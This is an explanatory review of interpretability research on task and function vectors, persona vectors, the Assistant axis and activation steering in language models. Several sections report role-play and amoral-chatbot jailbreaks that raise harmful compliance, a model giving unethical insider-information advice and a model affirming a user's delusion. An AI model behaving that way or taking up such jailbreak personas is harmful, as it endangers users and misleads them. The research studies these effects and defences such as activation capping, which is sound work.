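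The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J produced an antonym of x within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. Even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", which calls for a synonym, the vector raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%.

### Combining function vectors

If function vectors represent tasks as directions, it might be possible to build new tasks by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried this with tasks on lists of words. To get a vector for "give the antonym of the last word", they computed:

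(antonym of the first word) + (copy the last word) − (copy the first word)

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on all queries, including those it gets wrong with examples.

| Task for the last item in a list | Ten examples | Vector from examples of this task | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give the capitalised first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
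| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

For capitals and first letters, the combined vector did better than the prompt with ten examples, possibly because choosing a word and transforming it are separate operations in the model, so a vector can trigger both. The failure on antonyms is weak evidence against this explanation, because the vector taken directly from examples of the task failed too. The past-tense result is stronger evidence against it, because the model nearly always succeeded when given examples but reached less than a third of that accuracy with either vector.

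### Replacing the examples with one activation

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a related effect the same month, using a method that doesn't rank heads. For antonyms, they would run "hot → cold, big → small, plum →" and record the activation at the last arrow, at an intermediate layer. They call this activation a task vector. "Plum" is a dummy query, used so that the task vector doesn't contain the answer to the real query, "clean". They would then run "clean →" without examples and replace the arrow's activation at that layer with the task vector.

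Across 18 tasks and seven models, using a task vector in place of the examples kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of prompting with examples. With neither examples nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20% accuracy. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a later variant that averages the activations at arrow tokens over many prompts.

Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the examples and the vector conflict. They gave LLaMA examples of one task, such as turning "go" into "went", and inserted the task vector for another, such as turning "go" into "going". The model followed the inserted vector 95% of the time for this pair of tasks, and 77% and 78% of the time for two other pairs. The later layers could still attend to the examples, but evidently relied mostly on the vector at the arrow.

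The replacement also erased all the information about the original task in the arrow token's activation, so the vector did not have to override it. Replacing the whole activation showed that one token's activation can specify a task, but not that a single direction within it does. The function vector is closer to a steering vector because it works when added to an existing activation.

### How separate examples combine

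Function vectors average over many prompts, which hides how the examples in any one prompt contribute. Wang and colleagues separated the contributions, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They blocked the last token's attention to all the examples but one, recorded the resulting function vector, and repeated this for each example. They then tested whether a weighted sum of these vectors matches the function vector from the full prompt:

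v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The sums had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the original vectors and explained at least 87.5% of their variation, even though the weights depended only on an example's position and were the same for a whole batch of prompts. Adding the reconstructed vector to a prompt without examples recovered most of the original's effect. Each pair, such as "hot → cold", therefore seems to contribute its own estimate of the task, and the heads add these estimates together. This is roughly what CAA does when it averages the differences from many contrast pairs.

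The weights can vary between examples. With ordinary examples, the heads mostly give more attention to recent ones, but an ambiguous example gets less. For example, "cut → cut" could illustrate either the past tense or copying. In one test on the past tense, only three of ten examples were unambiguous. When the researchers prevented the examples from exchanging information, those three received 32% of the heads' attention to examples, close to the 30% they would get if it were spread evenly. With normal information exchange, their share rose to 61%. The model apparently uses earlier examples to identify the informative ones, which fits accounts of in-context learning as Bayesian inference.

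### What a single vector leaves out

A sum of examples may lose information that the separate examples contain. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like one example, blended from all the originals. They analyse a simplified transformer in which the blended example has input x̄ and output ȳ, and the prediction for a query q is

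prediction = ȳ(x̄·q)

The dot product is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of ȳ. In a two-way task, the model must turn x into y and y into x. Since x and y are then both predictions, both must be multiples of ȳ, so y = kx for some number k. Applying the rule twice multiplies x by k² and must give x again, so k is 1 or −1. The model can therefore solve only copying (y = x) and turning a vector into its negative (y = −x). Dong and colleagues regard antonyms as an example of the second.

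They tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper case to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Swap the case, both directions mixed | 100% | 55% |
| Translate between English and French, both directions mixed | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

With the task vector for swapping case, the model produced the right letter, but its choice of case was no better than chance. Accuracy fell much less with the antonym vector, as the theory predicts.

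However, the formula can't describe Llama accurately. If every prediction were a multiple of ȳ, a single vector could not turn 26 lower-case letters into 26 different capitals, yet it did so with 91% accuracy. The looser idea of a blended example explains the results better. "A → a" doesn't show a model what to do with "b", whereas "hot → cold" shows what to do with either word. Even so, the blend can be more useful than a real example. In Llama-13B, the vector scored 85% on a group of grammar and word tasks, compared with 56% for one example and 84% for three.

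Dong and colleagues also placed a different task vector at every arrow in the prompt. On two-way tasks with four examples, this raised accuracy from 70.4% with a single vector to 72.5%, so most of the errors remained.

Negation is a harder test of whether a vector can convey a task about opposites. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) compared antonyms with two tasks on whole sentences, such as "I do not call customer service often". One task is to find the negating word, and the other is to identify its scope, the words it affects. They used only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten examples. For finding the negating word, the best vectors restored about 90% of the correct answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, a newer model. For scope, the vectors restored between 0% and 50%.

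The models could do some versions of the scope task from examples. Qwen3-4B, for instance, copied out the affected words correctly 76% of the time. Longer answers may be harder to trigger with a vector, but GPT-J's vectors also had little effect when the answer was only the last affected word. On the scope task, replacing an activation worked better than adding a function vector, perhaps because replacement also removes earlier computations that point to a different answer.

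### The same task in different prompts

Most people who want an antonym ask for one instead of listing examples, so how far these findings apply to ordinary prompts depends on whether different prompts for the same task produce the same vector.

Small changes in wording seem to make little difference to how well a task vector works. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built vectors from the difference in average activation between prompts with and without examples, then tested 4,032 transfers from one wording to another, using eight wordings of each of 12 tasks in six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the antonym vector fell by less than 10 percentage points when the vector came from a different wording than the prompt it was added to. But every wording named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vectors may have only strengthened a request already in the prompt.

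Changing the format has a larger effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. For the same concept, such as antonyms, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by format rather than concept, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a format.

In one test, antonym vectors captured the form of the answer as well as the task. The researchers wrote a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, the model leaned towards the French word "salé" and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding an antonym vector from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French antonym examples instead promoted the beginnings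 of "sucré" and "doux", both French for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs are similar whenever the concept is the same, whatever the format. Vectors from these heads promoted "sweet" in all three cases, by 35 to 54 points, but had almost no effect on prompts that didn't already contain examples of the concept. These heads barely overlapped with the ones that supply function vectors. The model represents "antonym" largely independently of format, but that representation doesn't seem to be what makes the model perform the task.

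### Instructions and examples

Written instructions can also produce a usable task vector. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions for about 50 tasks. Because an instruction has no answers to shuffle, they replaced the instruction with uninformative text of similar length or probability, such as a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. They then patched the heads as before. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50%.

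Most of the heads were different, though. The 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 most important for examples had 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. That is still far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. The important heads for instructions changed little with the length of the instruction or the type of uninformative text, so an unstable ranking is unlikely to explain the small overlap.

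Adding the instruction and example vectors together usually worked better than adding just one, which suggests they contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector. Davidson and colleagues also combined heads found with one kind of prompt with average outputs from the other. Heads found with instructions were usually more useful for building a vector from examples than heads found with examples were for building one from instructions. The two mechanisms therefore overlap unevenly, though the researchers acknowledge that their method could have missed a shared representation elsewhere in the model.

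Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a candidate for a task representation shared by instructions and examples. The team, which included Todd and Bau from the original function vector work, this time selected attention heads by the words their outputs convert to. On antonym prompts, for example, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73% of the heads selected this way for a task appeared with both instructions and examples.

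This figure is not directly comparable with Davidson and colleagues' 4 to 7 heads out of 20, because Yang and colleagues counted a head if a word describing the task was among its top ten words on at least 10% of prompts. A head can meet this criterion without affecting the answer. Their patching experiment is stronger evidence. They recorded the heads' average outputs on instructions or on examples, scaled them up, and inserted them into prompts that contained only the query, such as "Japan:". Outputs from the two sources had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not work. The performance they recovered ranged from 10% to 90% across 17 tasks, so for some tasks most of the information must be carried some other way.

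These heads may also help explain why wording matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the same antonym questions varied up to fourfold between prompts. Across tasks, prompts that led to correct answers tended to activate more of the heads, and more strongly. When Yang and colleagues inserted stronger head outputs into prompts that had failed, some of those prompts succeeded. An instruction and a set of examples can thus act partly through a common signal of varying strength, but strengthening a weak signal does not show how much a successful instruction depends on it.

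## Measuring how instructions and conversations shift activations

Researchers found function vectors by starting with a working prompt and searching the model for whatever represented the task. Other researchers choose a direction first, give the model many prompts, and measure how far each one shifts the activation along that direction. If this shift predicts what the model then writes, the direction tracks the prompt's effect. This approach also suits long conversations, which are hard to study one attention head at a time.

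### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the search for directions that correspond to character traits, mainly evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Their procedure needs only the name of a trait and a short description:

1. A language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, and a set of questions likely to bring it out.
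2. The model under study answers the questions under each system prompt.
3. A judge model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard answers that don't match their instruction.
4. They average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then subtract the average for the discouraging prompts from the average for the encouraging ones.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method to base models. Its example for evil pairs a text about a man called Alex who wants only "the suffering of others" with one about an Alex who has "a strong ethical compass". CAA measures the difference in activations at a single answer letter, whereas a persona vector reflects how the model writes throughout a reply.

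To predict behaviour, the researchers record the activation at the last token of a new prompt and project it onto the persona vector. The judge then scores the model's reply. Across system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, the projection correlated with the later score at 0.75 to 0.83 for the three traits. The end of the prompt seems to be a good place to measure. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues also found, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), that the activation just before Claude Sonnet 4.5 replies predicts the emotion the reply expresses.

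Chen and colleagues also finetuned models on data that strengthened these traits, sometimes without being designed to. How far finetuning shifted activations along each trait's vector correlated with the change in behaviour, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97.

### Where the correlation comes from

A correlation of 0.8 does not mean that the projection can tell which of two similar prompts will produce the more evil reply. Suppose half the prompts encourage evil and half discourage it. The projections average 4 and 0, and the evil scores average 90 and 10. Within each half, projections vary with a standard deviation of 1 and scores with a standard deviation of 20, and the two are unrelated. The overall correlation is then

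(2 × 40) / √((4 + 1) × (1,600 + 400)) = 0.8

where 2 and 40 are half the gaps between the averages. The projection has identified the type of prompt and nothing else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations come mostly from differences between types of prompt. The correlations within one type were more modest, so they warn that the method may miss subtle changes.

In some cases almost no association remains after such a control. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied how Gemma 3 4B represents whether a gain or loss is final or still only on paper, a distinction that affects how much risk people take. They built a direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts, and it separated the two cases on new prompts. Across all prompts, each standard deviation increase in projection was associated with a bet 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000.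 When they controlled for prompt features such as subject and amount of money, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the projection had a correlation of 0.07 with the bet and 0.001 with a separate rating of risk. Adding the direction did not reliably change the bets either. A weak link is less surprising here than it would be for an "evil" vector, because this direction represents the situation rather than the behaviour.

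The evidence from a projection also depends on what researchers compare it with. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used persona vectors to show people what personality their system prompt would give a chatbot. They had another model write prompts that called for a trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variation in the projection for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. The projection therefore varies with the instruction, but the researchers did not compare it with the chatbot's replies. Shorter prompts with equivalent meaning also gave larger projections. In the user study, 80 participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits when scored against the projections, so some of the errors may lie in the projections themselves.

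Even if the projection onto a direction correlates with a behaviour under every control, this would not show that the prompt works through that direction, because the projection can correlate with a behaviour that the model produces through another mechanism. The correlation is still enough for monitoring, as long as it continues to hold.

### The space of personas

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped how models represent whole characters. They chose 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 240 questions in each role, including one about how they view people who take credit for others' work. The researchers kept the answers that a judge considered in character and averaged the activations from those answers to get a vector for each role.

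They then used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which these vectors differ. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, which is few for activations with thousands of entries. The roles were arranged similarly along the first component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The model's default character, the Assistant, was close to the evaluator end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the other leading components it was nearer the middle.

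The Assistant Axis is a simplified version of this component, computed as a difference in means:

v = (average activation as the default Assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

Adding or subtracting v changes how readily a model takes on a role. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma began writing mystical, poetic prose when steered far enough.

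Part of the Assistant axis exists before chat training. When Lu and colleagues added the Assistant direction to base models, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. Chat training may have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters the model had already learned in pretraining.

### Which conversations move the model

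Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, and tracked the average projection of each reply onto the axis. In conversations about coding and writing, the tested models stayed close to the Assistant end of the axis. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they drifted well away from it, although nobody had asked them to play a role.

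The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away. The latest message explained only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the message than on its previous position. But they did not include the message and the previous position in one analysis, and messages in the same conversation tend to be alike, so the drift might still build up over time.

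In one conversation, the projection and the behaviour changed together. A user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and the projection fell as the model began to give unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, the projection returned to the Assistant's range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs.

A larger experiment tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts harmful replies. The first turn gave the model one of the 275 roles and asked a harmless question, and the second asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore explains about 15–27% of the variation in harm. Some of the remaining variation depends on the character. For example, "angel" and "demon"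 are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Personas may be less stable during coding than these conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark covering 23 models from 10 organisations, reports that some models' personas drift substantially over long coding-agent sessions, especially in tone and in how the models describe themselves. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual tone, which is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that recent messages matter a great deal.

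### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant would also change replies that are already normal. Lu and colleagues therefore tried activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is scaled to length one. If τ is 10 and the projection is 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds 6v and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 responses, a value they say is roughly typical of the Assistant. They capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

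They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful responses 65–89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same requests on their own. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. In a separate conversation, a user who believed they were awakening an AI said their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality". With capping, its reply expressed doubt and steered the user towards healthier behaviour.

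Capping provides more than correlational evidence because it partly cancels the prompt's shift along a direction, which lets researchers measure how much of the effect remains. This is close to the test needed to show that prompts act through the direction. A reduction of nearly 60% suggests that much of these jailbreaks' effect depends on the shift away from the Assistant, and that a substantial part does not. The estimate is rough because the cap restores a typical value instead of the value the same request would have had without the jailbreak, and because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using the same jailbreaks and tests.

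### The same axis in other languages

Lu and colleagues calibrated the axis and the threshold in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris repeated the procedure for Qwen in 31 languages, using machine-translated prompts (*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, 2026). The cosine similarity between the English axis and those of the other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Axes from two separate runs in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so random variation explains little of the difference between languages. Similarity was generally higher for languages with more text on the web, though Chinese was an exception at 0.621.

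In all 30 other languages, the model's average projection as the default Assistant was below the English threshold, so capping at that threshold would alter ordinary replies that need no correction. The gap was largest for languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model is already closer to role-playing in these languages, which would fit earlier findings that it is easier to jailbreak in them. But the threshold would also fail if everything the model writes in Swahili, for example, had a lower projection for some unrelated reason, whether or not the model was in character.

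The differences in direction between languages had little effect on steering. In nine languages, the researchers used a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. Without steering, the model gave useful help with harmful requests 51% of the time, compared with 23% when steered strongly towards the Assistant and 58% when steered away. Steering away along a language's own axis raised the harmful rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis did. The part of the direction that the languages share may therefore produce most of the steering effect, even where the overall similarity is low.

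### When a direction changes its meaning

A fixed direction can also become misleading within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the first version of the classifier labelled false answers as true. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that tracks truth even when the model has been told to answer falsely.

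This direction still reversed for some questions. The researchers replayed a conversation in which an AI praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Answers to basic science questions mostly stayed on the correct side of the direction, but false answers about chakras moved to the true side. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to 0%. When the model read a debate between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the projections swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect.

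The conversation thus moved the activations and the answers together, as expected if the direction tracks behaviour. But the direction seems to track what the current character would assert more closely than what is true. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so a projection measured on short prompts may need recalibrating in long ones.

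### Persona prompts and empathy

Researchers build persona vectors from the same kind of instructions they later use to test them, so prompts are likely to move the model's activations along those vectors. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*) instead built directions from human replies to people seeking support online. They separated three parts of empathy: reacting emotionally, showing an understanding of the situation, and asking questions to explore it. For each part, they took the difference in mean activations between 100 replies with it and 100 without. Adding a part's vector at layer 15 raised the score for that part in all three models tested, but often changed the other scores too.

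They then compared prompts such as "You are a cynical person" with "You are a person". The cynical persona lowered the score for emotional reactions by up to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 2. But across all personas, the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the matching direction changed by at most 0.055. On average, the three directions together captured only about 3% of the squared length of the shift that a persona prompt caused.

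The three empathy directions account for about 3% of the squared length of the shift caused by the persona prompts, whereas three random directions among 4,096 would account for only about 0.07%. The part of the shift within the empathy directions is about 17% as long as the whole (the square root of 0.03). A small share can also have a large effect on behaviour if most of the rest has little effect on later layers. Comparing the personas with steering gives stronger evidence that they work differently. In Llama and Mistral, adding the emotional-reaction vector moved the score and the projection together, whereas persona prompts could change the score a lot with much less movement along the direction. The prompts may lower empathy in another way, or the vectors may describe how people express empathy better than how the model does. Ha and colleagues did not cancel the shift along the three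 directions, so they could not measure how much of the personas' effect depended on it.

### Why one prompt moves many directions

Ha and colleagues found structure in the other 97% of the shift. After they removed the three empathy directions, five components accounted for 27–30% of the remaining variation. One would expect this from how language models learn. In ordinary text, a cynical speaker differs from a neutral one in vocabulary, opinions and sentence length as well as warmth, and representing all of these helps a model predict the speaker's next word. The activations also contain information about the wording of the prompt.

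In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied what a role prompt adds, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Gemma 3 4B responded to emotional messages as itself or as one of four characters, including a teacher and a dog, and also wrote stories. At layer 17, the role-played characters shared 44 features with the default Assistant, whereas the stories shared only 7. These counts depend on strict filters, which kept only 225 of the 31,357 features active at that layer. In later layers, the characters gained features for concepts such as teaching or animals. Strengthening some of the shared features could make a character admit to being an AI. A role prompt thus seems to leave much of the Assistant in place and add a manner of speaking and a subject.

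The same mixing affects the directions that researchers extract from role prompts. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares directions for the same trait built from different pairs of fictional characters, one high in the trait and one low. Their median correlation was 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions for different traits. Each direction therefore captures both the intended trait and much that is specific to the two characters, and a prompt can raise the projection by matching either the trait or those other features.

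## Comparing the effects of a prompt and a steering vector inside the model

A prompt shifts a model's activations, and projecting that shift onto a direction chosen in advance measures only the part along that direction. A fuller comparison measures the whole shift an instruction causes and how much of it a steering vector can reproduce. The simplest vector to try is one made from the instruction itself.

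### Vectors made from instructions

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, ran models on requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with and without an added instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. They took the difference between the average activations at the last token and scaled it to length one, which gave a vector u. For format instructions, they steered with the rule

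h' = h + (z̄ − u·h)u

where z̄ is the average projection onto u when the prompt contains the instruction. After steering, every token has the projection z̄. This is the affine correction from the ablation studies, except that the reference value now comes from texts with the instruction.

They tested the vectors on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas. Heyman and Vandeputte later reran the method in *Steer Like the LLM*. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction in the rerun.

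| Model | Neither | Vector | Written instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 39.1% | 66.8% | 79.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9% | 29.0% | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 19.8% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 30.8% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The vector alone improved results by a quarter to a half as much as the written instruction did. Using both worked best, although the gain over the instruction alone ranged from 12 points in Gemma-2-2B to less than one in Mistral. In Gemma-2-2B, coherence also fell from 88.6 to 84.0 out of 100. Stolfo and colleagues originally got 30.1% with the vector in that model, so differences of a few points between methods mean little here.

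Some of the vector's failures come from averaging. For example, one type of instruction is to end with a particular sentence, such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" That sentence differs from prompt to prompt, so the averaged vector cannot specify which one to write. Length is easier to steer because it varies along a scale. When Stolfo and colleagues asked Phi-3 for a film plot, it wrote 15 sentences without steering, 3 with a conciseness vector at a coefficient of 20, and 1 at 40.

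Adding the activation difference that a prompt causes can have the opposite effect from the prompt itself. In the most surprising failure, the vector from instructions such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer" made the banned word more likely. A model needs to represent a word in order to avoid it, and the vector evidently conveyed the word better than it conveyed the ban. Later tokens can attend to the "not" when the instruction is in the prompt, but not when the model has only the vector. Stolfo and colleagues avoided the problem by making a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

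### A prompt as a change to every token

Stolfo and colleagues measured the instruction's effect at one token, the last before the reply. Heyman and Vandeputte measured it throughout the reply:

1. Give the model a question with an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, and let it write a response.
2. Feed the same response back to the model after the question without the instruction.
3. At each token i of the response, subtract the second activation from the first.

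Δ_i = (activation of token i with the instruction) − (activation of token i without it)

The response has to be the same both times, because otherwise the differences would partly reflect different words. Adding Δ_i to each token's activation at a given layer would by definition reproduce the prompted activations there. One can therefore describe prompting as a form of steering that uses a different vector for every token. Ordinary steering, which adds the same vector everywhere, can match it only under two assumptions:

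- All the changes lie along one direction, so that Δ_i = c_i·z for some fixed vector z.
- All the changes have the same size.

The second assumption is false. In Llama-3.2-3B at layer 16, a sycophantic prompt changed some tokens' activations strongly and barely affected others. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar variation for other traits and models. The changes tended to be large at the boundaries between sentences and at points where the reply could turn towards flattery or away from it. This makes sense, since a model that has just written "wonder" is likely to continue with "ful" with or without the prompt. A strong change at a few tokens can still affect the rest of the reply, because later tokens attend to them. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives conditions under which steering a single token has the same effect on attention as adding a token to the prompt.

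A constant vector that is strong enough for the important tokens is therefore too strong for most others. Stolfo and colleagues' rule varies the strength, but only to give every token the same projection, which a prompt does not do.

### Strength that depends on the token

Heyman and Vandeputte kept the first assumption and replaced the second with a weaker one, that the right strength for a token can be computed from the token's own activation before steering. They had a reason to expect this. The instruction reaches a token only through attention, whose weight depends on a dot product between a vector computed from the token's own activation and one computed from the instruction. They call the resulting method prompt steering replacement:

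h'_i = h_i + α·max(0, w·h_i + b)·z

Here z is the direction, w and b determine how strongly to push each token, and α sets the overall strength. If α is 1 and w·h_i + b is 3 at a full stop and −1 in the middle of a word, the method adds 3z at the full stop and nothing inside the word.

Gradient descent adjusts z, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. The researchers trained only on prompted responses that were coherent and showed the trait, so the method can do better than the prompt, which sometimes fails to produce such responses.

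The comparison covered three traits from the persona-vector dataset (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). Increasing the steering strength, α, usually produces more of the trait but less coherent text, so α was adjusted until the steered responses were as coherent on average as the prompted ones. The table gives the average trait scores out of 100.

| Method | Layers steered | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
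|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | one | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to match the prompt | one | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength | one | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to match the prompt | all | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength | all | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | none | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the score at one layer was 28.9 with the difference-in-means vector, 57.4 with a trained constant vector, and 66.8 with a vector trained in the same way but with token-specific strength. Most of the rise therefore came from training. In Llama-3.1-8B, token-specific strength contributed more than half of the rise. The difference-in-means vector also acted only on the response, while the others acted on the question too, but including the question made little difference for the trained methods.

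Steering every layer closed or nearly closed the gap with prompting in all three models. With every layer steered, varying the strength between tokens made little difference, and in Llama-3.2-3B the constant-strength vectors scored slightly higher. These scores therefore don't show that steering has to copy a prompt's uneven pattern across tokens to work as well as the prompt.

The single-layer scores also depend on the requirement of equal coherence. When the researchers accepted an average coherence of 80, the scores in Llama-3.2-3B rose to 46.1 for the difference in means and 91.1 for token-specific strength. Steering one layer can produce the traits, but it usually reduces coherence more than prompting does.

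### Measuring the distance from the prompt

Two methods can get the same trait score with quite different activations, so Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely each method reproduces the prompt's changes:

error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_method‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

The double bars denote a vector's length. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and the error without steering is 1.

A vector can point in exactly the right direction and still have an error above 1. Suppose a prompt moves one token's activation by 8 and another's by 1 along the same direction, and a constant vector moves both by the average, 4.5. The relative errors are 3.5/8 = 0.44 and 3.5/1 = 3.5, which average about 2. Tokens that the prompt barely affects count heavily in this measure, which puts constant vectors at a disadvantage.

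For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, every single-layer method's error jumped above 1 at the layer where the researchers intervened. In later layers it fell below 1, so the activations there were closer to the prompted ones than unsteered activations would be. By layer 26, ten layers after the intervention, even a constant vector's effect had begun to vary between tokens, as the prompt's does. The later layers evidently convert part of an unnatural change into something more like the effect of a prompt. This may explain why adding constant vectors at all layers works so well.

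The all-layer method with token-specific strength matched the prompt's effect most closely. For comparison, the researchers measured how far apart the effects of five differently worded instructions to be sycophantic were. From layer 10 onwards, the method's effect was closer to the prompt's than the five instructions' effects were to one another.

A good average of the prompts' effects would also be closer to each prompt than the prompts are to each other. Suppose each prompt's effect is s + e, where s is what all five wordings share and e is specific to one wording. An imitation that reproduces s exactly differs from each prompt's effect by the length of e. Two prompts' effects differ by e₁ − e₂, and if e₁ and e₂ are equally long and at right angles, this difference is √2, or about 1.4, times as long as either. The imitation has a further advantage because its training minimised almost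 the same distance that the test measures.

The result is still good evidence that simple vector additions can reproduce the effects that different wordings of a prompt share. It does not show that the prompt's whole effect lies along one direction. The method uses a separate direction for each layer, and later layers transform the vectors added earlier, so the accumulated change can point in different directions at different tokens.

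Heyman and Vandeputte also separated what the instruction adds at each layer from the total accumulated up to that layer. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that the persona-vector researchers had found best for steering was the last one where the instruction added a lot, or the one just after it. This is probably because most of the prompt's effect is present by that layer, and enough layers remain to act on it.

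### Why one direction is not enough for some instructions

The imitation was less successful on IFEval's format instructions. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the distance from the prompted activations, which suggests that moving activations along one direction cannot reproduce those prompts' effects.

Part of the problem is that five of the instruction types contain a number or a phrase. The same vector represents both "Include two sections" and a request for three, so it cannot specify how many sections to write. But instructions without such details are also difficult. A JSON answer has to open with a bracket, put quotation marks around each name and close every bracket it opened. To achieve this, the prompt probably has to change different tokens in different ways, and making a single vector stronger or weaker would not be enough.

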